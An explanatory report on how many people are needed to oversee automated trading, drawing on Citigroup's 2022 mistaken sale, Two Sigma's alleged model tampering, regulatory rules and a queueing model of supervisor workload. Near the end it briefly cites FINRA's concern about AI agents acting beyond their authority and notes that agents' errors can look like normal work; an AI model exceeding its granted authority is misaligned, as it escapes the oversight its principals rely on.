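The person covering would have had trouble doing both jobs at that moment, because the mistaken order produced both the alerts and the market fall that had clients calling. An arrangement that works on a quiet day can fail when an emergency adds work to both jobs at once.

Citigroup set up its E-Trading Risk and Controls team in 2018 to meet a legal duty to monitor trading independently. The team covered every type of asset, but its software filtered out nearly all the alerts about suspended orders. It emailed its first warning to Electronic Execution at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

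Three teams were supposed to catch mistakes, but Electronic Execution was standing in for the Algorithmic Service Desk and also receiving the risk team's warnings, so all three checks could fail if that one desk was preoccupied. Citigroup's German company depended on the same arrangement because, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades*, it had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London.

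Nasdaq had trouble reaching anyone who could explain the fall. It first tried the person Citigroup had registered as head of trading, but that person no longer held the job. It then took several calls and messages to find somebody in charge. Citigroup replied that only one of the five contacts was wrong. Nasdaq learned the reason for the fall at 10:09 London time, about an hour after the selling had stopped, and only because it had contacted Citigroup.

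The trader found the mistake almost by chance, after opening a risk tool at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising prices. The tool showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, concentrated in European shares and growing fast. The trader went back to the order, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30.

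investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022) quotes Citigroup as saying that day that "within minutes, we identified the error and corrected it". This was accurate, but the monitoring teams had contributed nothing to it. The trader noticed the error because one figure contradicted a clear expectation. The 711 warnings and 284 alerts had not led anyone to correct it.

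### Which alerts the software filtered out

Each regulator is inconsistent about which alerts the risk team missed. In their accounts of the morning, they write that the team's software filtered out all but eight of the 284 "information alerts" about large orders. Elsewhere they write that it filtered out all but eight of the alerts about orders suspended for sending too many messages. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 234 of these suspension alerts, of which the software removed 226.

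The filtered alerts were more likely the suspension alerts, because the 226 filtered out and the eight that remained add up to 234. Filtering out all but eight of the 284 information alerts would have removed 276, a number neither regulator gives. The 234 also fits the count of suspended orders. Adding the eight orders that the price control suspended gives 242, the total in the table, although the regulators do not make this connection.

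Electronic Execution could see all 284 large orders as soon as they arrived but did not act. The risk team saw only eight of the 234 suspensions, so it had little sign of how large the problem was. Adding people to the risk team would not have helped much, because they would have seen the same eight.

The suspension alerts were also less useful for preventing the incident, because the algorithm's controls could suspend an order only after it had started trading. The information alerts came earlier but did not hold orders for review. If orders above $25 million had needed approval from the monitoring desk, the sale would not have gone through while the desk was unstaffed. But a bank's traders may legitimately send many orders of that size, and holding each one would delay ordinary business.

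### The limit that New York had

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. In 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The mistaken basket was 111 times that size. The FCA concludes that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole basket before any order reached the algorithm.

The final pop-up showed a total, so the software could evidently add up the separate orders, even though missing data had kept the $100 million soft block from showing the basket's value.

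Neither regulator explains why London went without the block for nine years. London also lacked a hard volume limit on orders sent through the algorithms, which had only a soft block at 30% of a share's average daily trading volume. Orders that traders sent straight to an exchange could not exceed 95% of that volume. The FCA found that the 95% limit would also have stopped every order in the basket. Citigroup already used both controls elsewhere.

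Limits on single orders cannot replace a limit on the basket. Citigroup later cut its hard block on orders in a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. Even then, a basket of 349 orders, each just under the limit, could total $87 billion. ESMA wants firms to address this same weakness by keeping a running total.

A $4 billion basket limit still lets smaller mistakes through. If the trader had typed one extra zero in the correct field, the resulting $580 million basket would have passed New York's hard block and triggered only a soft block. A lower limit would catch more errors but also stop more genuine trades, which somebody would have to review and release.

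### The earlier warnings

Citigroup had plenty of people examining its controls in the years before the incident. The Prudential Regulation Authority lists several findings that pointed at parts of what later failed:

- In May 2018 the Electronic Execution desk did not see an alert in time, and the company lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence.
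- In August 2020 internal auditors found that nobody checked whether traders were right to override soft blocks, including those in the order management system used on 2 May.
- In November 2020 auditors tested 31 controls in the business where the trader worked and rated only 61% effective. Only three of the 31 were automated.
- In May 2021 the company sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all. A software change in January had accidentally switched off several controls on duplicate orders, volume and price. The exchange noticed first, because the disabled control produced no alerts for Citigroup's monitoring staff.
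- In September 2021 auditors found that independent real-time monitoring existed in some areas but needed to cover more.

The regulator had also raised the weak controls with Citigroup in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In August 2020 it sent trading firms a letter stressing the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. It raised preventive controls again in its feedback to Citigroup in January 2022, three months before the incident.

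Citigroup fixed most of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had identified, and it kept the regulator informed. In November 2020 an audit of electronic execution concluded that front-office monitoring of certain limit breaches was working effectively. An outside reviewer appointed after the incident found that the company tested its systems one at a time and had never tested how later systems handled an order after a trader overrode a soft block. That may explain why so much checking missed the danger.

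### Too few people or poor controls?

There is a stronger case for blaming staff shortages at Citigroup than at Knight, where senior people saw the problem immediately. Citigroup's specialist desk had been one person short for a year and was empty that day, and its replacement had other work to do. The FCA found that the company had too few staff in the region with the right skills and experience for this monitoring. Someone who watched the bank's own orders every day might have recognised 284 large orders from one trader as a mistake.

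It is less clear how much a full desk would have helped. The algorithm sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. Suppose a specialist had phoned the trader after two minutes, and the trader had then taken three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order, as actually happened. The algorithm would have sold roughly $560 million of shares instead of $1.4 billion. But the European index reached its 4% fall within five minutes, so the market would probably have fallen anyway.

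As with Knight's emails, no public figure shows how many such alerts arrived on an ordinary day, so even the desk's regular staff might have been slow to react. The Prudential Regulation Authority is confident that passing on the alerts could have led to an immediate cancellation, while the FCA says only that it may have led to an earlier one.

The controls explain more than the staffing does. If New York's basket limit had been in place, the desk could have been empty all day without consequence for this order. Poor design also limited what the people on duty could do. The trader's warning list was too long to read, and the risk team's software hid most of the suspensions. Those faults would have existed at any level of staffing.

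Still, controls depend on staff outside the monitoring desk, who needed to notice that London lacked New York's limit, review the 15% threshold and test the systems together. The regulators give no staff numbers for that work, so too few people may have been doing it. The repeated audits make it more likely that the bank failed to follow through than that it lacked reviewers. On the evidence, the missing limit explains why the incident happened, and thin monitoring cover helps explain why it lasted 14 minutes.

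### The remedies and fines

On 5 May Citigroup cut the hard block on single orders to $250 million. It returned the price threshold to 5% on 5 or 6 May (the regulators give different dates). On 13 May, 11 days after the incident, it added a $4 billion hard block on baskets and the 95% limit on orders sent through the algorithms. London then had the protection that New York had had for nine years. None of these changes involved hiring, and neither regulator reports whether the company filled the vacant post. Citigroup's auditors and compliance staff had also identified other repairs, and the company expected to finish the remaining ones by the end of 2025.

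The FCA fined the company £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines came to about $79 million (Daily Sabah, *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures*), well above the $48 million trading loss. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) noted that the Prudential Regulation Authority had never before enforced its algorithmic trading rules. BaFin, the German regulator, fined Citigroup's German company nearly €13 million, and Nasdaq's exchanges in Stockholm and Helsinki imposed smaller fines.

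The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the London desks that used the order management system, counted from May 2013, when New York introduced its basket limit.

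## Two Sigma's unauthorised model changes

By March 2019, staff at the New York investment firm Two Sigma had recognised that too many people could alter the numbers controlling some of its trading models. The firm took about four years to deal with this, during which US authorities allege that a researcher secretly changed at least 14 models. Reaction speed was not the problem, since Two Sigma's staff had years to act, unlike the Citigroup staff who had minutes to notice a bad order.

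In January 2025 the SEC published findings against Two Sigma, which settled without admitting or denying them. In September 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought civil and criminal cases against the researcher, Jian Wu. Their claims about Wu are allegations that they would have to prove in court.

### How the models set trades

Two Sigma managed about $60 billion in 2023 and had around 2,000 employees. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023) describes its models as thousands of lines of code that use data to make predictions, which then dictate trades. A researcher designs a model to forecast the prices of shares or other assets, and the firm approves it before using it with clients' money.

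The code relies on parameters, which are numbers that determine how much each piece of data counts. A hypothetical model might forecast a share's return by multiplying the company's latest profit surprise by 0.4 and its recent price move by 0.1, then adding the results. If someone changes the 0.4 to zero, the model ignores the profit surprise, but a reviewer who reads only the code won't see the change because the code is the same.

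Two Sigma kept the parameters of some models in a database. Staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to it, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025).

### Four years with a known weakness

The SEC (2025) found that employees had identified the weakness in or before March 2019. The first change it attributes to Wu came in November 2021, so the firm had at least 32 months to restrict access before the first alleged abuse.

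| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 or earlier | Staff recognise the weakness | Finding |
| November 2021 | Wu starts changing models | Allegation |
| Summer 2023 | Executives learn of the changes | Press report |
| August 2023 | The changes end | Allegation |
| October 2023 | Two Sigma tells its clients | Press report |
| 16 January 2025 | The firm settles with the SEC | Public record |
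| 11 September 2025 | US authorities announce charges against Wu | Public record |

Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, having repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation. The SEC's main finding was that the firm had breached its duty to clients by failing to deal reasonably with a weakness it knew about. The settlement also covered compliance and supervision failures, and a separate breach of the whistleblower protection rule.

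"Doing nothing for years is not the answer," the SEC's acting head of enforcement said in a statement quoted by Investment Executive. The SEC objected to the delay itself, and did not need to show that the firm had intended harm.

### What the researcher allegedly changed

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) chiefly alleges that Wu made changes that caused his models to effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, then told the firm that his models produced unique forecasts.

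According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, a release from the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan, Wu waited until the firm had approved and released the models, then secretly changed their parameters. Prosecutors allege that Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. They allege that when the firm discovered the tampering, Wu changed the parameters again to hide it. They charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and described Wu as a fugitive at the time.

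The alleged motive was pay. Wu received $4.2 million for 2020, $2.8 million for 2021 and about $23 million for 2022. A copy of a forecast that already works will tend to look accurate, so a firm that believes the copy is new may pay a lot for it, even though it adds no information. None of the published summaries explains how Two Sigma calculated Wu's pay, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the alleged changes would account for.

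Wu denied responsibility for the losses in a court filing in December 2023, almost two years before the charges. He blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. Someone close to the matter told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had changed the models' calibration but not the models themselves. The reporters could not establish whether Two Sigma prohibited unauthorised calibration. Aaron Brown, an experienced quantitative investor with no knowledge of the case, told them that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

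The SEC's findings against Two Sigma support Wu's claim that the firm's controls were weak. They don't show that Wu had permission, since people can often open databases they aren't authorised to edit. Routine calibration would also be an odd way to describe making one model copy another. The public documents don't establish whether other researchers changed models without approval. If they did, the firm's problem went well beyond one person.

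### Which funds gained and lost

Zuckerman and Chung report that the changes produced gains of $450 million in some funds and losses of $170 million in others, compared with how the funds would otherwise have performed. The SEC later put the harm at $165 million or more.

The funds that gained included some in which Two Sigma's own executives and employees invested. Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma values rogue researcher gains and losses at $620m* adds that outside investors had money in those funds too. Clients bore most of the losses. The net gain of $280 million didn't help clients whose money was in a losing fund, and it doesn't show that the altered models were better. The funds had taken risks the firm had not chosen, and some of those risks happened to make money.

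### Why limits and kill switches would have missed it

The SEC alleges that the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies, but it does not allege that any trade broke a limit. The orders probably looked like the firm's other orders, so a pre-trade control could have caught them only by comparing them with the orders the approved model would have generated.

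Copying between models can raise a fund's risk without making any single bet larger. Suppose a fund backs ten models equally, and the profit or loss on each typically varies by $1 million a day. If the models are independent, their gains and losses partly cancel out, and the fund's total typically varies by about $3.2 million (the square root of ten, times $1 million). If all ten make the same forecast, nothing cancels and the total typically varies by $10 million. A limit on the fund's overall position might cap the damage, but it would not reveal that the models were all making the same forecast.

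Loss limits would have been unlikely to catch the changes. Over the 22 months of alleged changes, $165 million averages about $360,000 per trading day, which Knight lost roughly every two seconds. Zuckerman and Chung date the changes to a single year, which would make the daily average about $660,000. Either amount is small for a firm with $60 billion under management, though it would have been a larger share of the funds affected.

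Some of the harm may not have appeared as a loss. A fund that earned 7% when its approved models would have earned 9% has cost its clients money, but its accounts show a profit. That shortfall wouldn't trigger a limit based on actual losses.

A kill switch would have worked, but the trades looked normal, so nobody watching the orders had a reason to use it. Additional monitoring staff would have had no reason to either. The same problem arises with AI agents whose errors look like normal work.

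Two Sigma's executives found the changes by comparing models with one another. In the summer of 2023 they learned that some forecasts were more closely correlated than expected, and they traced this to Wu. It was the right check, but according to the SEC's dates it came more than a year and a half after the first change.

### Controlling who can change a model

The most direct protection would have been to stop researchers from changing a live model on their own, which software can do by blocking any new parameter until a second person approves it. Software can also compare every live parameter with the approved version each night and report any difference. Knight had no second person check its installation, and Two Sigma's database apparently allowed one person to change a model without anyone else's approval.

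A reviewer also has to work independently of the researcher. If Wu did use misleading test data, a colleague who looked only at the results could have approved a bad model in good faith. The reviewer would need to choose the data and rerun the test. The alleged cover-up also suggests keeping the record of changes where researchers cannot edit it.

Even careful reviews of single models can miss copying, because each copy may forecast well. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, recommends assessing models together as well as individually, since they may depend on one another or share data and methods. This advice fits what went wrong at Two Sigma, although the guidance is non-binding, is written for banks (mainly those with over $30 billion in assets), and excludes generative and agentic AI.

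Approval takes time, which gives a trading firm a reason to resist it. Researchers recalibrate models as markets change, and a model that waits a week for approval may trade on outdated numbers. A firm could let small adjustments through automatically and send only large ones to a reviewer. But someone could then make a large change in many small steps, so the software would have to measure how much each model differs from the version a reviewer last approved.

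Reviewing model changes need not take many people. Suppose 200 researchers each make one change a week, and each change takes an hour to review. That is 200 hours a week, or five full-time reviewers, one for every 40 researchers. If each researcher makes a change every working day, the firm needs 25 reviewers. The number of reviewers depends on how often the models change, and hardly at all on how many orders they send.

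### Why more staff would not have closed the gap

Two Sigma had skilled people, and some of them had spotted the weakness. Hiring more researchers with the same access could have made things worse. If each person with access had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, a firm with 100 such people would have about a 10% chance of at least one case that year, and a firm with 200 would have about an 18% chance.

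The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The 2011 guidance it replaced called for "incentives, competence, and influence", according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The employees who reported Two Sigma's weakness were evidently competent enough to find it. Either they lacked the influence to get it fixed, or the people who had the influence did not treat it as their job.

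The firm's leadership may be part of the explanation. Its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, were the only members of its management committee, and they could not agree on what its senior executives should be responsible for. *Cofounders of a $60 billion hedge fund disagree about nearly everything* (Parmar, 2023) reports that the firm warned in a regulatory filing that the dispute was hindering research and engineering projects. Restricting access to a database is an engineering project, so the dispute may have hindered that too. Wu's court filing blamed the weak controls on the dispute.

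But Wu had an obvious interest in blaming the founders. The firm made its disclosure in March 2023, four years after staff recognised the weakness, and no public document shows that the dispute delayed this repair. It's also possible that managers knew about the open database and thought misuse unlikely.

At AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager owned by the French insurer AXA, the person with authority prevented the repair of an error in the firm's investment model. Programmers introduced the error in January 2007, exposing clients to excess risk, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011). Nobody found it until June 2009, 29 months later, and it took another five months to fix.

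The SEC found that Barr Rosenberg, who had developed the model, learned of the error that June and told others to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately. In October he denied to the board that the model had any significant errors. The firm told clients only in April 2010, after learning that the SEC was about to examine it. Clients lost $217 million. Rosenberg accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the industry.

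With more programmers, the firm might have found the error before June 2009. After that, the people who knew about it needed a way to reach the board without going through Rosenberg. The directors were already discussing the model's performance at a meeting in October, so a direct report from one of those employees could have exposed the error then.

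## What the rules say about staffing

None of the main European, British or American rules on automated trading sets a minimum number of people per algorithm. Regulators adopted rules or guidance after both the Flash Crash and Citigroup's mistaken sale without setting one. They have written detailed requirements for automatic limits but mostly left each firm to decide how many people it needs.

### The European standard

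The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Article 3 requires firms to employ "a sufficient number of staff with the necessary skills" to manage their systems and algorithms. The regulation does not define "sufficient", but it is more specific about skills. Staff must understand the algorithms, the trading strategies, the firm's legal obligations, and how the firm tests and monitors its systems. Risk and compliance staff must also be able to follow up automatic alerts and have enough authority to challenge the traders.

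Four other articles affect how many people a firm needs.

| Article | What the firm must do | Who must be available |
|---|---|---|
| 2: compliance | Ensure that compliance staff have a general understanding of how the algorithms work | Compliance staff who can use the kill switch, or can always contact someone who can |
| 12: kill switch | Be able to cancel any or all open orders immediately, and trace each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client | Not specified |
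| 15: pre-trade controls | Block orders by price, value, volume and number of messages; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | A designated person to switch the strategy back on |
| 16: real-time monitoring | Watch all algorithmic trading while the firm is sending orders, with alerts within five seconds | The trader in charge and an independent risk function, both within reach of regulators and exchanges |

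Article 16 comes closest to setting a minimum number of staff. The trader in charge cannot also be the independent monitor, so a firm needs at least two people watching whenever it sends orders. But the article does not limit how many algorithms they may watch. Two people could monitor two algorithms (one per person) or 1,000 (500 per person). To object to two people monitoring 1,000, a regulator would have to argue that they are not "sufficient" under Article 3. The firm can also hire an outside company as its independent monitor, and Article 16 does not stop that company from watching several firms at once.

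The five-second limit applies only to the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner". Under the preamble, they should act as soon as possible, taking into account "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure". A firm can therefore consider the cost of responding faster, and it's hard to say whether Tyler Capital's half hour would count as timely.

Article 15 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk function has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it. The amount of this work depends on how many blocked orders the firm wants to release, so a firm with few algorithms but badly chosen limits could have more of it than a firm with hundreds of algorithms.

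Firms must assess their own compliance every year. An annex lists facts they should consider, including how many algorithms run in parallel and how many full-time staff the firm has. An assessment can therefore contain both numbers needed to calculate a ratio of staff to algorithms, but the regulation does not require anyone to calculate it. The ratio would be a misleading measure of oversight because the staff figure includes the back office, which settles trades and keeps records.

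### The American rule

The main US requirement is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and brokers had to follow from July 2011. It ended "naked access", in which a broker let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks.

The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains why the rule relies on automatic limits. Its example is a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to detect the problem, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. If they take one minute, it still sends $360 million worth. A control that rejected orders once the total reached $10 million would stop the algorithm in less than two seconds.

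The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must keep these financial controls under their "direct and exclusive control". The SEC understood that, before the rule, some brokers relied only on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

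The only monitoring staff the rule mentions are "appropriate surveillance personnel", who must receive immediate reports of completed trades. It doesn't specify how many a broker needs or how quickly they must act. A neighbouring rule for dealers in privately negotiated derivatives comes a little closer to a staffing requirement. Under it, management must check that the firm has committed "personnel resources with appropriate expertise" to monitoring risk, but it doesn't specify how many people either.

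Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply. This gives the chief executive a reason to ask whether enough people maintain the controls. At Knight, however, the reviews behind the certificate did not cover the possibility of a router malfunction. FINRA asks brokers whether they test their controls and use the results for the certificate. Doing so would make the certificate better evidence that the controls work than a signature alone.

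Since January 2017, FINRA has also required the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithmic strategies for trading shares to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The requirement extends to those who supervise this work day to day, but not to every programmer on the team.

By requiring registration, FINRA recognises that part of oversight takes place before trading begins. Registration also gives FINRA a named person to question when a strategy goes wrong. But FINRA does not cap the number of strategies one registered person may be responsible for. The exam mainly covers trading rules, so it would not show whether a developer knew how to install new code safely on eight servers.

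### What the FCA found at ten firms

In its 2025 review, the FCA assessed how well ten firms that trade with their own money followed the British version of the European rules. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. The quality of human oversight varied more. At some firms, compliance staff had very strong technical knowledge and questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At others, they knew too little to challenge trading behaviour effectively, and some had a weak understanding of the pre-trade controls.

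A headcount rule could easily miss this problem. If none of a firm's five compliance officers understands the algorithms, hiring five more like them won't help. Training might, but some of the ten firms had left compliance training out of their self-assessments.

The clearest sign of understaffing was that small teams at some firms were under pressure from surveillance alerts. Alerts tended to stay open longer at firms without formal procedures for handling them, so better procedures might clear part of the backlog without hiring. These alerts are less urgent than the live ones that Citigroup's staff failed to pass on, because they concern trades that have already happened. But a backlog delays investigations, and a manipulator may keep trading in the meantime.

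The FCA followed up with each firm individually. It required attestations from two of the ten, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). An attestation is a formal statement in which a firm commits to an improvement or confirms that it has made one. By September 2025, the FCA had sent no further data requests on the subject.

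The FCA released its original data request with the same reply. The published review gives no staff numbers and doesn't list what the FCA asked for, so outsiders can't use it to compare the firms' oversight ratios.

The FCA is in a better position to calculate these ratios. Its *Information on algorithmic traders* (2026) reports that the FCA register listed 1,575 people as algorithmic traders in February 2026. Most of the ten firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, and many of the inventories showed who owned each algorithm and who could operate it. The FCA could divide a firm's algorithms by its registered traders, although the published count does not separate people who watch live orders from those with other duties. The resulting ratio would also leave out independent risk staff who are not registered as algorithmic traders.

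### ESMA's briefing and the guidance on AI

In 2024 ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls to follow up on the crash that Citigroup had triggered two years earlier. ESMA (2026) published the resulting guidance in February 2026. It is not binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect (*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*).

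The briefing is no more specific than the regulation about how many people a firm needs. ESMA writes that the resources firms use to monitor alerts "might vary" with the type of trading, its volume and the algorithms involved. It is stricter about who counts as an independent monitor. The head of a trading desk does not count, because the desk's traders report to that person, and neither does an IT department, because it lacks the power to challenge a trader. Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk belonged to the technology division, so it could not have served as the independent monitor even if it had been fully staffed.

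ESMA also recommends that repeated soft blocks alert the monitoring staff as well as the trader. At Citigroup, one trader could dismiss 711 warnings alone. ESMA expects firms to record how often each pre-trade control is triggered, and these records would be a better basis for staffing decisions than a count of algorithms.

The European trading rules do not mention AI, but ESMA applies their general requirements to it. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of their firm's algorithms, so ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. CMS notes that many AI tools may not meet this standard. Hiring more compliance officers would not help if nobody at the firm can explain the model.

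ESMA also describes AI models that produce trading signals for conventional algorithms to turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It asks firms to account for the risks of such signals when designing pre-trade controls. It warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a major change that nobody has tested, and suggests that firms consider testing again after retraining a machine-learning component. For a firm that retrains its models every week, this testing could take far more staff time than watching the models trade.

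The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list, although ESMA notes that the list is reviewed annually. Adding them could increase paperwork considerably, but trading rules already require firms to monitor their algorithms.

In the United States, FINRA has begun to issue guidance on AI agents. Its *GenAI*, from December 2025, suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, track its actions and restrict what it can do. It also suggests they consider where to have a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews or approves some of the agent's work.

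A month later, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described agents that analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out trades with "varying levels of human oversight". Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists agents acting beyond their authority among the risks FINRA identified. Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) reports that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their AI controls further in 2027. The December 2025 suggestions are for each broker to consider, so two brokers could use the same agent with very different numbers of supervisors.

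### Should the law set a number?

A fixed minimum number of staff would be easier to enforce than a requirement for "sufficient" staff. The FCA did not publish its finding that Citigroup had too few suitable staff until 2024, two years after the crash. With a numerical minimum, the year-long vacancy on the bank's monitoring desk might have been a breach from the start. A compliance officer would also have a stronger case for another post if the law required it.

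A minimum staffing level for all firms could also reduce the pressure to understaff monitoring. A firm that hires extra monitoring staff has a cost its competitors can avoid. If every firm had to hire them, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for doing so.

Some safety rules do set ratios. US airlines must carry roughly one flight attendant for every 50 passenger seats. The ratio works partly because seats are easy to count and each one adds a similar amount of work in an evacuation.

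Algorithms are hard to count and differ greatly in how much work they create. Suppose the law required one overseer for every 20 algorithms. The hypothetical desk with 40 algorithms would need two people, or 100 if it counted the same algorithms as 2,000 strategies. To make counts more consistent, ESMA's briefing defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective. Supervisors could use this definition to reject the most extreme counts, but firms could still argue about what qualifies as one objective.

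Even if algorithms could be counted perfectly, the rule would treat one with a $5 million position limit the same as one with a $500 million limit. Firms could also reduce their required staff by merging several algorithms into one. That could make a firm less safe, because staff might no longer be able to stop one part without stopping the rest.

A required staffing ratio might also encourage firms to hire more people to monitor trading when they need better controls instead. Knight could have had more than enough staff to meet a ratio and still lost a great deal of money, since its senior staff saw the positions growing almost immediately. Citigroup could have counted the person covering for the absent team toward its ratio, even though that person's own desk was busy with clients.

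The flexible standard avoids these problems and suits both a trading firm with ten employees and a large bank. Its weakness is that each firm decides what staffing is sufficient. Regulators can check that decision in advance through reviews like the FCA's, but the FCA's covered only ten firms, and the previous one was in 2018.

On balance, the case against requiring a fixed number of people per algorithm is stronger. There is a better case for requiring at least one trained person on duty who has the authority to stop trading and no other job during that shift. Article 16 already requires monitoring throughout trading hours but does not rule out other duties. The stricter requirement would have directly addressed Citigroup's cover arrangement. It would be expensive for a firm with ten employees, so very small firms might be allowed to share that person or trade under tighter limits instead.

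### Do oversight duties give false assurance?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, raises a more basic objection to rules that rely on people. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, 14 emphasise that people keep discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

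Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. People fail to act because the system raised no alert, or they follow its advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. In one study Green cites, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, but Green finds that doing so typically makes the outcomes worse.

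Requiring people to oversee an algorithm may cause harm if they can't do it well. Green argues that the requirement gives a false sense of security about a faulty algorithm and lets the organisation shift blame to the person overseeing it. But Green also cites a study of a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green writes about government but says much of his analysis applies elsewhere. It fits Citigroup fairly well, since the bank's three monitoring teams would have looked reassuring on an organisation chart. Automation bias could explain why the risk team did not act when its software hid most of the alerts, but the covering desk's failure had more to do with divided attention.

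A regulator could reply that Green is criticising a different kind of oversight. He uses the term to mean a person judging a single decision as the algorithm makes it. Trading rules seldom depend on this. They rely first on automatic blocks, and then on monitoring staff to notice abnormal trading and stop it. Recognising that a $444 billion order is a mistake should be much easier than predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime.

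The regulator could add that trading rules already include part of what Green proposes. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to submit the justification for public approval. European trading firms must test and authorise each algorithm before launch. Their risk staff also write a yearly validation report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. The public plays no part in these checks.

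This reply is weakest on Green's demand for evidence that the human part works. The European regulation requires firms to test each year whether their procedures, including monitoring, can withstand market stress. But the tests it specifies only check that the systems can handle high volumes. A firm could pass them without finding out how quickly its staff respond to an alert.

Regulators could also require firms to test their staff. A firm could send a mistaken order through a copy of its systems, without warning the people on duty, and measure how long they take to stop it. The result would be better evidence of "sufficient" staffing than a headcount. If the staff took 14 minutes, the firm would have to improve its monitoring or set limits tight enough for it to survive a mistake that lasts 14 minutes.

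## How many automated systems one person can supervise

A simple formula gives the number of systems one person can supervise, based on how often each system needs help and how long the help takes.

### The workload formula

Suppose c people supervise N systems. Each system raises a matter that needs a person λ times an hour on average, which is its intervention rate. A person takes s hours to understand and settle one such matter, which is the handling time. Every hour, the systems create Nλs hours of work, so the share of time that people are busy is:

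Nλs / c

If each system needs a person's attention twice an hour, for three minutes each time, it takes up six minutes an hour. A person who spends 70% of their time on this work has 42 minutes an hour, enough for 7 systems. If each system needs attention only once every ten hours, it takes up 18 seconds an hour on average, and the same person can supervise 140. The person responds to a system 14 times an hour in both cases, so the workload is the same.

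The other 30% of the person's time is important because matters arrive at uneven intervals. Some arrive while the person is handling another, and the wait grows steeply as the share of time the person is busy approaches 100%. The table gives average waits from standard queueing theory for systems that each raise 0.1 matters an hour. It assumes that matters arrive at random, that handling times vary widely around three minutes, and that a system waiting for help can still raise other matters.

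| Share of time busy | Systems per person | Average wait with one person on duty | Average wait with ten people sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 3 minutes | 1 second |
| 70% | 140 | 7 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 90% | 180 | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 190 | 57 minutes | 5 minutes |

Going from 140 to 190 systems per person adds 36% to the work but makes the wait for a lone supervisor eight times as long. A team of ten copes much better at the same ratio, because somebody is usually free. A small firm with one person on duty therefore needs fewer systems per person than a large firm to answer as quickly. But when a team shares a queue, whoever answers may not know the system involved.

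ESMA expects firms to keep records of triggered controls. These records would help firms estimate λ, but they would also have to time their staff to find s.

### When many systems fail at once

The waits in the table assume that systems fail independently. If a bad data feed instead made a fifth of the 140 systems fail at once, one person would need 84 minutes to settle the 28 resulting matters, and the average system would wait about 40 minutes before the person got to it. Ten people sharing 1,400 systems would also need 84 minutes, because the same failure would leave them with 280 matters to settle.

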